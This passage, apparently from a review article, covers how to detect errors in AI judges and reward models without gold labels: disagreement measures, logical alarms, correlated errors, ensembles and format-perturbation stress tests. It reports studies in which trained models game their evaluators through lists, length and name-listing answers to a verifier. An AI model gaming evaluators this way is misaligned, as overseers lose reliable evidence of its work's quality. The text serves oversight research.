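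Another approach is to train new models to find the deployed model's mistakes. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) start with an ensemble of models and flag the inputs on which most of them disagree with the deployed model. They give each flagged input a provisional label that differs from the deployed model's, then train a new ensemble partly on those labels. The new ensemble tends to flag more mistakes. After several rounds, the estimated accuracy is the share of inputs left unflagged.

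Estimating a deployed model's error from its disagreement with check models works if the check models are right wherever the deployed model is right, and either right or divided among themselves wherever it is wrong. The first condition is fairly easy to meet because all the models learn from the same labelled data. The second fails when the check models share the deployed model's errors, and the method then overestimates accuracy. Chen, Liu and colleagues' version outperformed earlier methods across 59 tasks and reduced the estimation error on wildlife camera images by at least 70%.

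Later work was less encouraging about using such estimates as a safeguard. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) finds that label-free methods predict accuracy surprisingly well on average over many shifts, but don't show how accurate any individual estimate is. The estimates also become less accurate as the classifier's true error rises. The paper proposes estimating an upper limit on the error instead, though it notes that no such limit can hold for every possible shift.

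### Alarms based on logic alone

An operator can draw some conclusions from disagreement without assuming independence or calibration. When two graders disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 20% of answers, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to accuracy on each type of item. The operator chooses a minimum accuracy and checks whether any possible answer key would let all the graders meet it. If none would, at least one grader must be falling short, whatever the true answers are.

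The worked example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader says whether chatbot a or chatbot b gave the better answer, or calls a tie. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was a vote among the benchmark's creators. They gave these verdicts:

| | a | b | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Grader 2 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose we require both graders to be right on more than two-thirds of the comparisons whose correct answer is a, and likewise for b and for ties.

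- Grader 2 said a only 4 times, so it can be right about at most 4 of the a's. If the key had 6 or more, its accuracy on them would be two-thirds or less. The key can therefore have at most 5.
- Grader 2 called only 3 ties. By the same reasoning, the key can have at most 4.
- Grader 1 said b only 10 times, so the key can have at most 14 b's.

That allows at most 5 + 4 + 14 = 23 comparisons, but there were 25. So no answer key lets both graders exceed two-thirds on every label, and an alarm set at that level would correctly go off. We can't lower the limit further, because with a key of 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties, both graders can reach at least two-thirds on all three labels.

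Corrada-Emmanuel claims more than this, reporting that these verdicts are enough to trigger an alarm set at 50%. A companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, puts the trigger even lower, with Corrada-Emmanuel stating that any setting above 46% would work. Both claims are wrong for the published counts. The following key has 6 a's, 14 b's and 5 ties, and it matches the published number of comparisons for every pair of verdicts:

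| Grader 1 said | Grader 2 said | Comparisons | Correct answer in this key |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | a |
| a | b | 2 | a |
| Tie | a | 1 | a |
| b | b | 10 | b |
| Tie | b | 4 | b |
| Tie | b | 2 | Tie |
| Tie | tie | 3 | Tie |

With this key, both graders are well above 50% on every label:

| | Accuracy on a | Accuracy on b | Accuracy on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
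| Grader 2 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 14 of 14 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

An alarm set at 50% should therefore have stayed silent. The general method is still sound, but an operator who uses it should check the calculation by looking for a key like this one.

The graders did much worse than this key suggests. Corrada-Emmanuel also had human experts' votes for the 25 comparisons. Judged by those votes, Grader 1 was right on only 25% of the a's and Grader 2 on only 14% of the ties. Overall, Grader 1 was wrong on 44% of the comparisons and Grader 2 on 40%. They disagreed on 9 of the 25, which by itself proves only that their error rates add up to at least 36%. If a correct key exists, the alarm gives no false positives, but it can miss a lot of error.

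Comparing two judges' verdicts item by item can reveal more than comparing their totals. Suppose each judge chooses A on 10 of 20 items and a tie on the other 10, but they never give the same verdict on the same item. Their totals match, but at most one judge can be right on each item, so they can't both be more than 50% accurate, whatever the correct labels are.

Disagreement doesn't show which grader is wrong, or whether the items have correct answers at all, which is a concern for matters of taste. Human experts agreed on about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. Two experts who disagree on about 20% of items can't both be more than 90% accurate, and an answer key built from their votes will contain errors too.

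This method also fails when the models make the same errors, because complete agreement does not rule out any error rate. The alarm then does not go off, whereas the agreement-rate method may give the operator a reassuringly low error estimate.

### What a change over time adds

A single disagreement rate is hard to interpret because the operator doesn't know how far it lies from the true error rate. But if that gap stays the same, the change in disagreement between two readings equals the change in error. For example, if two judges' disagreement is always 10 points below their average error rate, a rise in disagreement from 12% to 18% means that their average error rate has also risen by 6 points, from 22% to 28%.

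Kirsch and Gal provide some support for this. In their experiments, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, with a roughly constant offset, even though calibration deteriorated. But they compared groups of images with different amounts of disagreement and did not follow a system over time. Nobody optimized the images against the networks either, so the offset may be much less stable during training.

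A rise in disagreement can prove that a judge has got worse if the operator has gold labels for older outputs. Suppose those labels show that two judges were each wrong on 5% of answers at the start of training, and the judges now disagree on 20% of current answers. At least one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 20%, and at least one judge must now be wrong on 10% or more. This holds even if the judges aren't independent or calibrated, as long as there are enough answers to rule out chance.

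A fall in disagreement is much more ambiguous, because the chatbot's answers may have become clearer and easier to grade, or they may contain more of a shortcut that fools both judges. In the earlier example with three judges, disagreement between any two falls from 18% to 14.4% as the shortcut spreads to a fifth of the answers, while each judge's error rate rises from 10% to 28%. A rise in disagreement is therefore a reason for an operator to investigate, but a fall should not be taken as evidence that the target still tracks quality.

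To make the readings comparable, the operator should keep the same judges, grading instructions and set of prompts throughout. Having the judges regrade a fixed set of old answers each time also helps. If disagreement has risen on those answers too, the judges have changed, perhaps because a supplier updated one of the models. If it has risen only on new answers, the chatbot is more likely the cause.

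Small samples can produce apparent trends by chance. If the disagreement rate is near 15% and each reading uses a separate sample of 1,000 answers, the difference between two readings has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a change of less than about 3 points could easily be noise. With 5,000 answers per sample, the operator can detect a change of about 1.4 points.

Even a large, real rise in disagreement doesn't show that quality has fallen. The chatbot may have started giving better answers in an unfamiliar style that only one judge recognizes as better. A person can find out with little effort by reading some of the disputed answers. They should also read some high-scoring answers on which the judges agree, because any mistakes the judges share would be there.

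## When evaluators share their mistakes

A search for answers that all the judges rate highly tends to find answers they all overrate. This happens even when a developer uses only the panel's average grade, because a mistake that all the judges make raises the average by the full amount, while one judge's mistake raises it only slightly.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab write judge j's error on an answer as

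e_j = c + u_j

where c is the error that all the judges share and u_j is judge j's own. The parts are independent and average zero, and every judge's individual error has the same variance, Var(u). If J judges grade an answer, the error in their average grade has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

If the judges are equally lenient, their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their grades around the panel's average, is

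Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding judges shrinks the individual part of the first formula but doesn't change c, and c doesn't appear in the second formula. If both variances are 1, the variance of the error is 2 with one judge and 1.11 with nine, and it stays above 1 however many judges are added.

Adding judges to a panel makes its grade more accurate, but a larger share of the remaining error is common to all the judges. If errors are normally distributed, the shared part makes up, on average, a fraction Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)/J) of any error in the panel's grade, where c is the shared error, u is each judge's own error, and J is the number of judges. In this example, that fraction is half for one judge and 90% for nine.

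Disagreement among evaluators does not reveal their shared mistakes, however many answers the developer searches through. When errors are normally distributed, the spread of the grades around their average is statistically independent of that average. The best-scoring answer out of a thousand therefore has the same expected disagreement as an answer picked at random, even though its grade is much more inflated.

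### How many judges a panel is worth

Survey statisticians have long used a formula for how much information correlated answers contain. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the panel's average is as accurate as the average of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 2.3.

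These figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 items from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Kohli also asked the judges how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies or contradicts the second, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people per item. Other researchers have since applied the formula to larger panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses ten open-weight models, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, uses 21 combinations of models and prompts.

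| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, main test | 10 | 0.21 (implied by the formula) | 3.5 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, safety preferences | 10 | 0.27 (implied by the formula) | 2.9 |

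A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In Kohli's main test on sentences, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If they had erred independently, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

The models' errors could be correlated just because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, and the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and models may not find the same items hard. The majority view also isn't always right on ambiguous sentences. Neither problem seems to explain the whole result, since the effective number was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

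An operator can't calculate ρ, the correlation between the judges' errors, without gold labels to identify those errors. They can estimate it from older labelled outputs, but that estimate may be too low for current ones. If optimization has favoured answers that fool every judge, the judges' errors are now more correlated, and the panel is equivalent to fewer independent judges than before.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

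Language models often make the same mistakes, so using judges from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

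Judges can share mistakes more often than random picking would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But an operator has the same problem whether two judges share a mistake because they were trained similarly or because the mistake is easy to make.

Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

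Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The adjustment matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A simple version of their measure is

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

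so an observed overlap of 91% would score 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Their full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine language-model judges mark written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the small model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the larger one 51%. The study found a correlation and doesn't establish that similar mistakes cause higher marks. It also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

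A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted grade and write no text. On criteria graded on a scale, the two types of judge agreed with each other more than with human graders. Passing a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, because the language models mostly made mistakes on the same cases.

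### How far a search can inflate the score

Suppose a developer generates K answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average grade. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on how much that grade overstates the answer's quality, on average:

overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K)

Here b is the panel's average leniency on the prompt. It raises every candidate's grade equally, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The quantity v describes the spread of the error in the panel's average grade. If the errors are normal, v is their variance, which equals σ² divided by the effective number of judges.

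The square root of log K (a natural logarithm) appears because the proof assumes that large errors are very rare, with the chance that an answer's error exceeds t being at most exp(−t²/2v). Among K answers, the expected number with errors above t is therefore at most K × exp(−t²/2v), which equals one when t = √(2v log K). Doubling this t requires K⁴ answers instead of K, for example 10,000 instead of 10.

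These are the limits when σ is 1 and b is zero:

| Panel | K = 10 | K = 1,000 | K = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.44 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

With nine correlated judges, a search through 1,000 answers has the same limit as a search through about 32 answers with one judge. More generally, a panel worth two judges lets a developer square the number of answers searched before reaching the limit for a single judge. This helps, but a long optimization run can use up the benefit.

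The formula gives a ceiling on overstatement, but the actual amount is often much lower. In simulations with normal errors, Afrin and Shihab found that overstatement never exceeded 56% of the ceiling, because the chosen answer usually wins partly on quality. The ceiling no longer holds if large errors are more common than the proof assumes. Training can also invalidate it by moving the model towards types of answers that the panel overrates, so that the average error is no longer zero.

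### Agreement across prompts can hide poor choices

A search compares answers to the same prompt, but people often check judges by pooling grades from many prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that pooling can be misleading even with one judge. GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its grades correlated at 0.47 with reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

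Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% in the reference scores. The judge's grades reflected which prompts tended to get good answers, but this doesn't help anyone choose between four answers to the same prompt. Choosing by its grades achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. Adding deliberately bad answers to the dataset raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge any better at distinguishing the original answers.

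Some of the loss came from ties, because the judge used only about 20 different scores. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement on a set of matched pairs, up from 21% when it scored each answer separately. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget.

Pooling grades across prompts could mislead the operator of a panel in the same way. Judges that all give low grades on hard prompts will seem to agree, even if they disagree about which answer to each prompt is best. The operator should therefore subtract each judge's average grade for a prompt before measuring agreement. This also removes differences in leniency, which would otherwise count as disagreement.

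### Reward-model ensembles under pressure

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. The models were small by current standards. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

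In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. With the plain average, it declined when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent a decline, but a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

Disagreement between the reward models was also a useful warning in these experiments. When Coste and colleagues trained a language model against the plain average of the five reward models' scores, the variance between those scores almost tripled, which suggests that the language model was exploiting errors that only some of the reward models made. But the set-up probably favoured ensembles, because the gold-standard model also produced the training labels, so the reward models couldn't all inherit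 a human rater's bias.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, an evaluator preferred the answers chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble to the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

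The 90% figure comes from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead evaluated answers with a language model that had not seen those data, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made answers worse, probably because that model shared fewer of the ensemble's mistakes.

Even the separately pretrained ensembles had shortcuts that every member rewarded:

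- *Lists.* A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
- *Length and copying.* Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post.
- *Missing detail.* Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

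Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles miss these shortcuts because reward models disagree mainly about borderline cases. Optimization can push answers far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

Disagreement still rose overall during their training runs, as it did in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so rising disagreement and a growing shared error can occur together. An operator who investigated only the disputed answers could fix those and still miss the lists. Counting how often answers used a list would have revealed the change without quality labels, though someone would still have to decide whether it was an improvement.

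In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems using scores from several evaluators instead of an answer key. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. Accuracy had also collapsed with a single evaluator, and using several only made the score curve smoother. An operator without the answer key might have trusted the smoother curve more.

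### What ensembles still buy

An ensemble is still worth using instead of a single judge, because averaging reduces the errors that its members don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models in an ensemble are unbiased, training against their average approaches the best achievable quality as the ensemble grows, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the models share a bias, the result approaches whatever the biased average rewards.

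Kohli is less favourable, since the best single judge matched or beat the nine-judge panel on every dataset. But finding the best judge requires gold labels. On the main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, the best judge 71.8%, and the average judge 67.5%. An operator who can't tell which judge is best would gain about 4.5 points on average by using the panel instead of picking a judge at random. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge even though its 21 members were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

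Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five reward models on mathematics problems and checked the final answers with a program. Each panel chose among 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. The five-model panel picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. It also reduced overstatement by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked correct answers significantly more often than the plain average.

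The panel still chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37%. The model that wrote the answers had just 360 million parameters, and only 3% of its attempts were correct, so the result may not carry over to stronger models or other tasks. The formal guarantee that Afrin and Shihab calculated for these problems was too loose to be useful.

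An earlier test with two small models and no answer key measured error against a separate reward model. Four judges from three model families were worth only about 1.5 independent judges. Going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement in the chosen answer's score by 33% for one model and 46% for the other, but the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best one shrank by only 10% and 16%.

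Making the judges more different usually helps more than adding similar ones. In Kohli's main test, halving the correlation would raise the effective number from 2.2 to 3.5, whereas doubling the panel to 18 judges would raise it only to about 2.4. There are several ways to look for more independent members:

- *Separate pretraining.* This helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but it is expensive, and models pretrained by different companies can still make similar mistakes.
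- *A different model family instead of a new prompt.* In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The difference was much smaller in Kohli's main test, at about 0.44 and 0.39, so an operator should measure it on labelled examples.
- *Different evidence.* One judge could read a summary while another checks each of its claims against the source. The second judge might then catch an invented claim that sounds plausible to the first.
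- *Exact checkers.* A program that runs code or compares a final answer with the correct one isn't swayed by confident prose. It can still miss faults that its tests don't cover.

Asking judges to reason before answering does not reliably reduce their shared mistakes. In Kohli's experiment, it raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

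### A rising score with falling disagreement

A fall in disagreement is ambiguous, as the previous section explained, and it is most dangerous when the score is rising, because the combination looks like success. Suppose nine judges grade a chatbot's answers at the start of training and again later. This table shows two ways to get the same later readings:

| | Early | Later, better answers | Later, shared shortcut |
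|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Average shared error | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Variance of individual errors | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Average grade** | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| **Disagreement** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The operator sees only the last two rows, in which the panel seems both happier and more certain.

This danger follows from the formulas for shared and individual error. In the 2023 experiments, however, disagreement usually rose as training continued.

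Penalizing disagreement among the judges makes a fall in disagreement even harder to interpret. The penalty reduces the reward the chatbot gets for exploiting one judge's mistakes, but not for exploiting a mistake that all the judges share. Disagreement may then stay low only because training rewards low disagreement. The penalty did improve the gold score in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so this is not a reason to avoid it. But an operator who uses it should get at least some evidence about quality from a source that plays no part in training.

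## Testing whether a score survives changes that should not matter

An operator can find out whether every judge on a panel overrates lists by rewriting a chatbot's list-filled answers as plain paragraphs and having the judges grade them again. If the grades fall although the content is the same, the judges were rewarding the layout. The test also works with a single judge.

An operator can check a training run by comparing the score gain with and without formatting. Suppose a chatbot's average grade rises from 6.0 to 7.5 during training. The operator converts a sample of old and new answers to plain paragraphs, and the judge gives the old ones 5.8 and the new ones 6.0. The gain shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.2, so most of the apparent improvement came from layout. The old answers need converting too, because the conversion may make any answer slightly worse.

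If layout doesn't matter to readers, a score gain that disappears when only the layout changes was not a gain in quality. But layout sometimes does matter. Numbered steps, for example, make a recipe easier to follow. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which changes should not affect the score, and this decision supplies some of the information that gold labels would otherwise provide.

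### Programs and models without an answer key

Software engineers often can't tell whether a program's output is right. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking whether the program's answers to related questions are consistent with each other. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. On a large map, it is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But if there are no one-way roads, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns 34 in one direction and 31 in the other, at least one answer is wrong. Matching answers don't prove that the program works, because a bug could add the same amount to both distances.

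Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to models that may be better at a task than the people evaluating them. In chess, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. They gave 200,000 such positions to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). For 0.6% of the positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. Even a beginner can tell that at least one of the two ratings must be wrong, without knowing the correct rating.

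Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts, where the probabilities that something happens and that it doesn't should add up to 100%. GPT-4's answers missed this total by more than 20 points on 10.9% of questions. When they told it to consider both versions of the question together, the figure fell to 2.9%. But large differences between its answers to paraphrased questions became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3%, so passing one check is weak evidence of passing the others.

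Consistency is only useful here if it goes with accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on language models' forecasts and compared the results with what later happened. The best check on questions from forecasting sites used the rule

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error, partly because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Violations of the 100% rule had a correlation of 0.60 with error on the same questions, but the correlation was −0.36 on questions based on news articles.

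Paleka and colleagues then adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate, so consistency is also a proxy that can improve without quality improving. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the 100% rule and the paraphrase check without knowing anything, but fails the check on conditional probabilities because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. An operator should therefore prefer checks that a trivial strategy can't pass.

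### Choosing the changes

Reward models can fail simple tests of this kind. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of changes to answer pairs from RewardBench and had ten reward models rank the answers in each pair. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always had its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always had it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats left the mathematics unchanged but lowered ranking accuracy from more than 95% to 73% in one case.

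Wu and colleagues mainly compared rankings instead of raw scores. Stray quotation marks around an answer might justify a slightly lower score, but adding them to both answers should not change which is better. Wu and colleagues had labels showing the better answer, but an operator without labels can still count how often the ranking flips. Each flip means the reward model was wrong either before or after the change, unless the answers are equally good.

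The expected result depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. In an example from *SANE* (2026), adding relevant detail to an answer should lower its concision score but raise its coverage score if the detail was missing. Some tests should also make an answer clearly worse. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes rewrites that violate the grading criteria, which should change the judge's verdict.

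### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, combine two kinds of changes into one number for each answer. Their Evaluator Stress Test works as follows:

1. *Format variants.* Make five versions with a different layout, for example without headers or with bullets in place of paragraphs. The meaning stays the same and the length stays within 5%.
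2. *Content variants.* Make five versions that paraphrase the answer or extract its key information but keep the layout.
3. *Meaning checks.* Use software to confirm that each variant still means the same as the original.
4. *Grading.* Have the same judge score the original and all the variants.

Format sensitivity, F, is the original's score minus the average score of its format variants. Content sensitivity, C, is the original's score minus the average score of its content variants. The test then calculates

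G = F / (F + C + ε)

where ε is a tiny number meant to prevent division by zero. Akter and colleagues say that G lies between 0 and 1, and they flag an answer as gaming the judge when G exceeds 0.6.

Two main checks test whether a variant keeps the original's meaning. One converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and requires a similarity above 0.85. The other uses a model to estimate whether each text implies the other and requires a probability above 0.7 in both directions. About 94% of format variants passed. Human reviewers considered 87% of a sample equivalent to the originals, so the checks are imperfect. They are still useful, because the false-alarm rate was 18.3% when format variants failed them and 6.2% otherwise.

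*RATE* (2024) also checks the score by rewriting the rewrite. For example, an operator could turn bullets into paragraphs and then back into bullets. If the score doesn't return to roughly its original value, the rewriting probably changed something besides the layout.

### Problems with the ratio

The paper gives the sensitivities for one legitimate answer and one that exploits format, but not the resulting values of G, which are easy to calculate:

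| Answer | Judge's score | Human score | F | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, concise summary | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Repetitive text with many bullets and headers | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |

The test classifies both correctly, but the second value is outside the stated range. Because C is negative, it reduces the denominator. If the judge had preferred the content variants even more, with C at −0.40, G would be 0.31 / (−0.09), or about −3.4. The test would then fail to flag the answer even though the evidence against it was stronger.

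A simple fix is to replace negative sensitivities with zero before calculating G. The second answer then gets a G of 1, and the first stays at 0.35. The operator should also require F to exceed some minimum. Otherwise an answer with an F of 0.003 and a C of 0.001 would have a G of 0.75, although none of the changes had much effect on the judge's score.

The content variants have a more basic problem because they are faithful paraphrases, which a good judge should score the same as the original. C should then be close to zero, and G close to 1 for any answer whose layout raised its score even slightly. To show that the judge responds to content, a variant has to make the content worse, but then it should fail the meaning checks. An operator could instead measure C with versions that have a known defect, such as a missing step, and apply the meaning checks only to the format variants.

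The direction of the format change also matters, because only removing a shortcut can show whether an answer has benefited from it. In their summarization experiment, Akter and colleagues report that changes such as adding bullets and headers raised scores by 0.23 on average. This shows that the judge gives higher scores to answers with this formatting, but not that the original answers had benefited from it. By the paper's formula, F would even be negative.

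Akter and colleagues also claim a mathematical guarantee that, for a flagged answer, the judge's score exceeds the human score on average by at least 1.5 × C, minus allowances for imperfect variants. But 1.5 × C is −0.18 for the repetitive answer in the table, so the guarantee doesn't show that the judge overrated it. The proof also drops a term for how much the judge overrates the format variants. If the judge underrates plain text, that term is negative and the guarantee can fail.

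### How well it detected gaming

Akter and colleagues trained language models on four tasks: summarizing posts, following instructions, handling unsafe requests, and answering questions at length with citations. They combined each task with two model sizes, two training methods and two judges, for a total of 32 conditions, and sampled outputs at 10 checkpoints in each. Human raters annotated 1,200 pairs of responses and found gaming in about 17% of them.

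The full system adds two other detectors to the stress test. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the other looks for cases where final answers become more accurate while the reasoning behind them gets worse.

The paper reports an overall precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that human raters also considered gaming) and an overall recall of 78.6% (the share of gaming cases that the system flagged). But these figures match its results for summaries graded by GPT-4, and every other combination of task and judge in the same table did worse. Elsewhere, the paper gives an overall precision of 71.7% and recall of 75.2%, which correspond to an F1 score (a combination of the two) of 0.734. Precision would also be lower if gaming were rarer than in this sample.

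| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.534 |
| Disagreement within a reward-model ensemble | 0.687 |
| Full system without the stress test | 0.694 |
| Full system without the human-correlation detector | 0.706 |
| Full system | 0.734 |

Adding the stress test to the other two detectors improves the result by four points, and the full system beats ensemble disagreement by just under five. The gain is modest but useful, because a format test can reveal shortcuts that every member of an ensemble rewards.

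The same paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall in games, simulated robots and other reinforcement-learning environments. These figures are weak evidence about perturbation tests because *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported identical ones for six other detectors, none of which perturbs the environment. Two of the six also compare the proxy with the true reward, which an operator without gold labels doesn't have.

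### What remains without human labels

Akter and colleagues' system depends on human labels in several ways, although they say it needs none beyond calibration. They chose the 0.6 threshold to maximize F1 on human annotations. Their method of combining the detectors' votes must also be fitted to labelled cases. The human-correlation detector needs new human scores throughout training, although the paper describes human audits as optional and lists correlation trends among the signals available at every later checkpoint. The reasoning detector requires information about whether answers are correct.

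The early warning also depends on human scores. The paper reports a median lead of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline in quality, with the middle half of cases between two and four. It demonstrates this lead with the human-correlation detector, which raised the alarm at checkpoint 3 or 4, depending on the judge. It reports no separate lead time for the stress test, so an operator without human scores can't count on three checkpoints of warning.

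When Akter and colleagues used a threshold that requires no labels, the 90th percentile of recent G values, F1 fell only from 0.734 to 0.726. They don't report F1 with the human-correlation and reasoning detectors also removed. If the separate losses added up, F1 would be about 0.68, roughly the same as for ensemble disagreement. That estimate is crude, and the ensemble's F1 may also depend on a tuned threshold.

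A percentile threshold is also poorly suited to detecting when exploitation begins. If G is stable, about 10% of answers will exceed its 90th percentile, no matter how many exploit the judge. An operator could instead set a fixed threshold using answers from before training and watch whether the share above it grows. This doesn't require labels, but it assumes that the early answers contain few shortcuts.

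Therefore, only the variants, the automated meaning checks and the two sensitivities work without people. They can show that a judge rewards layout and by how much, but not how large the effect must be before readers would consider the answers worse.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) describe a test that avoids this difficulty in a narrow setting. They gave language models descriptions of toy trains and asked for a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A program checked whether the rule gave the right direction for every train. A model can pass this check without finding a rule by listing the eastbound trains by name, so they renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A list of names fails this second check, while a real rule still passes.

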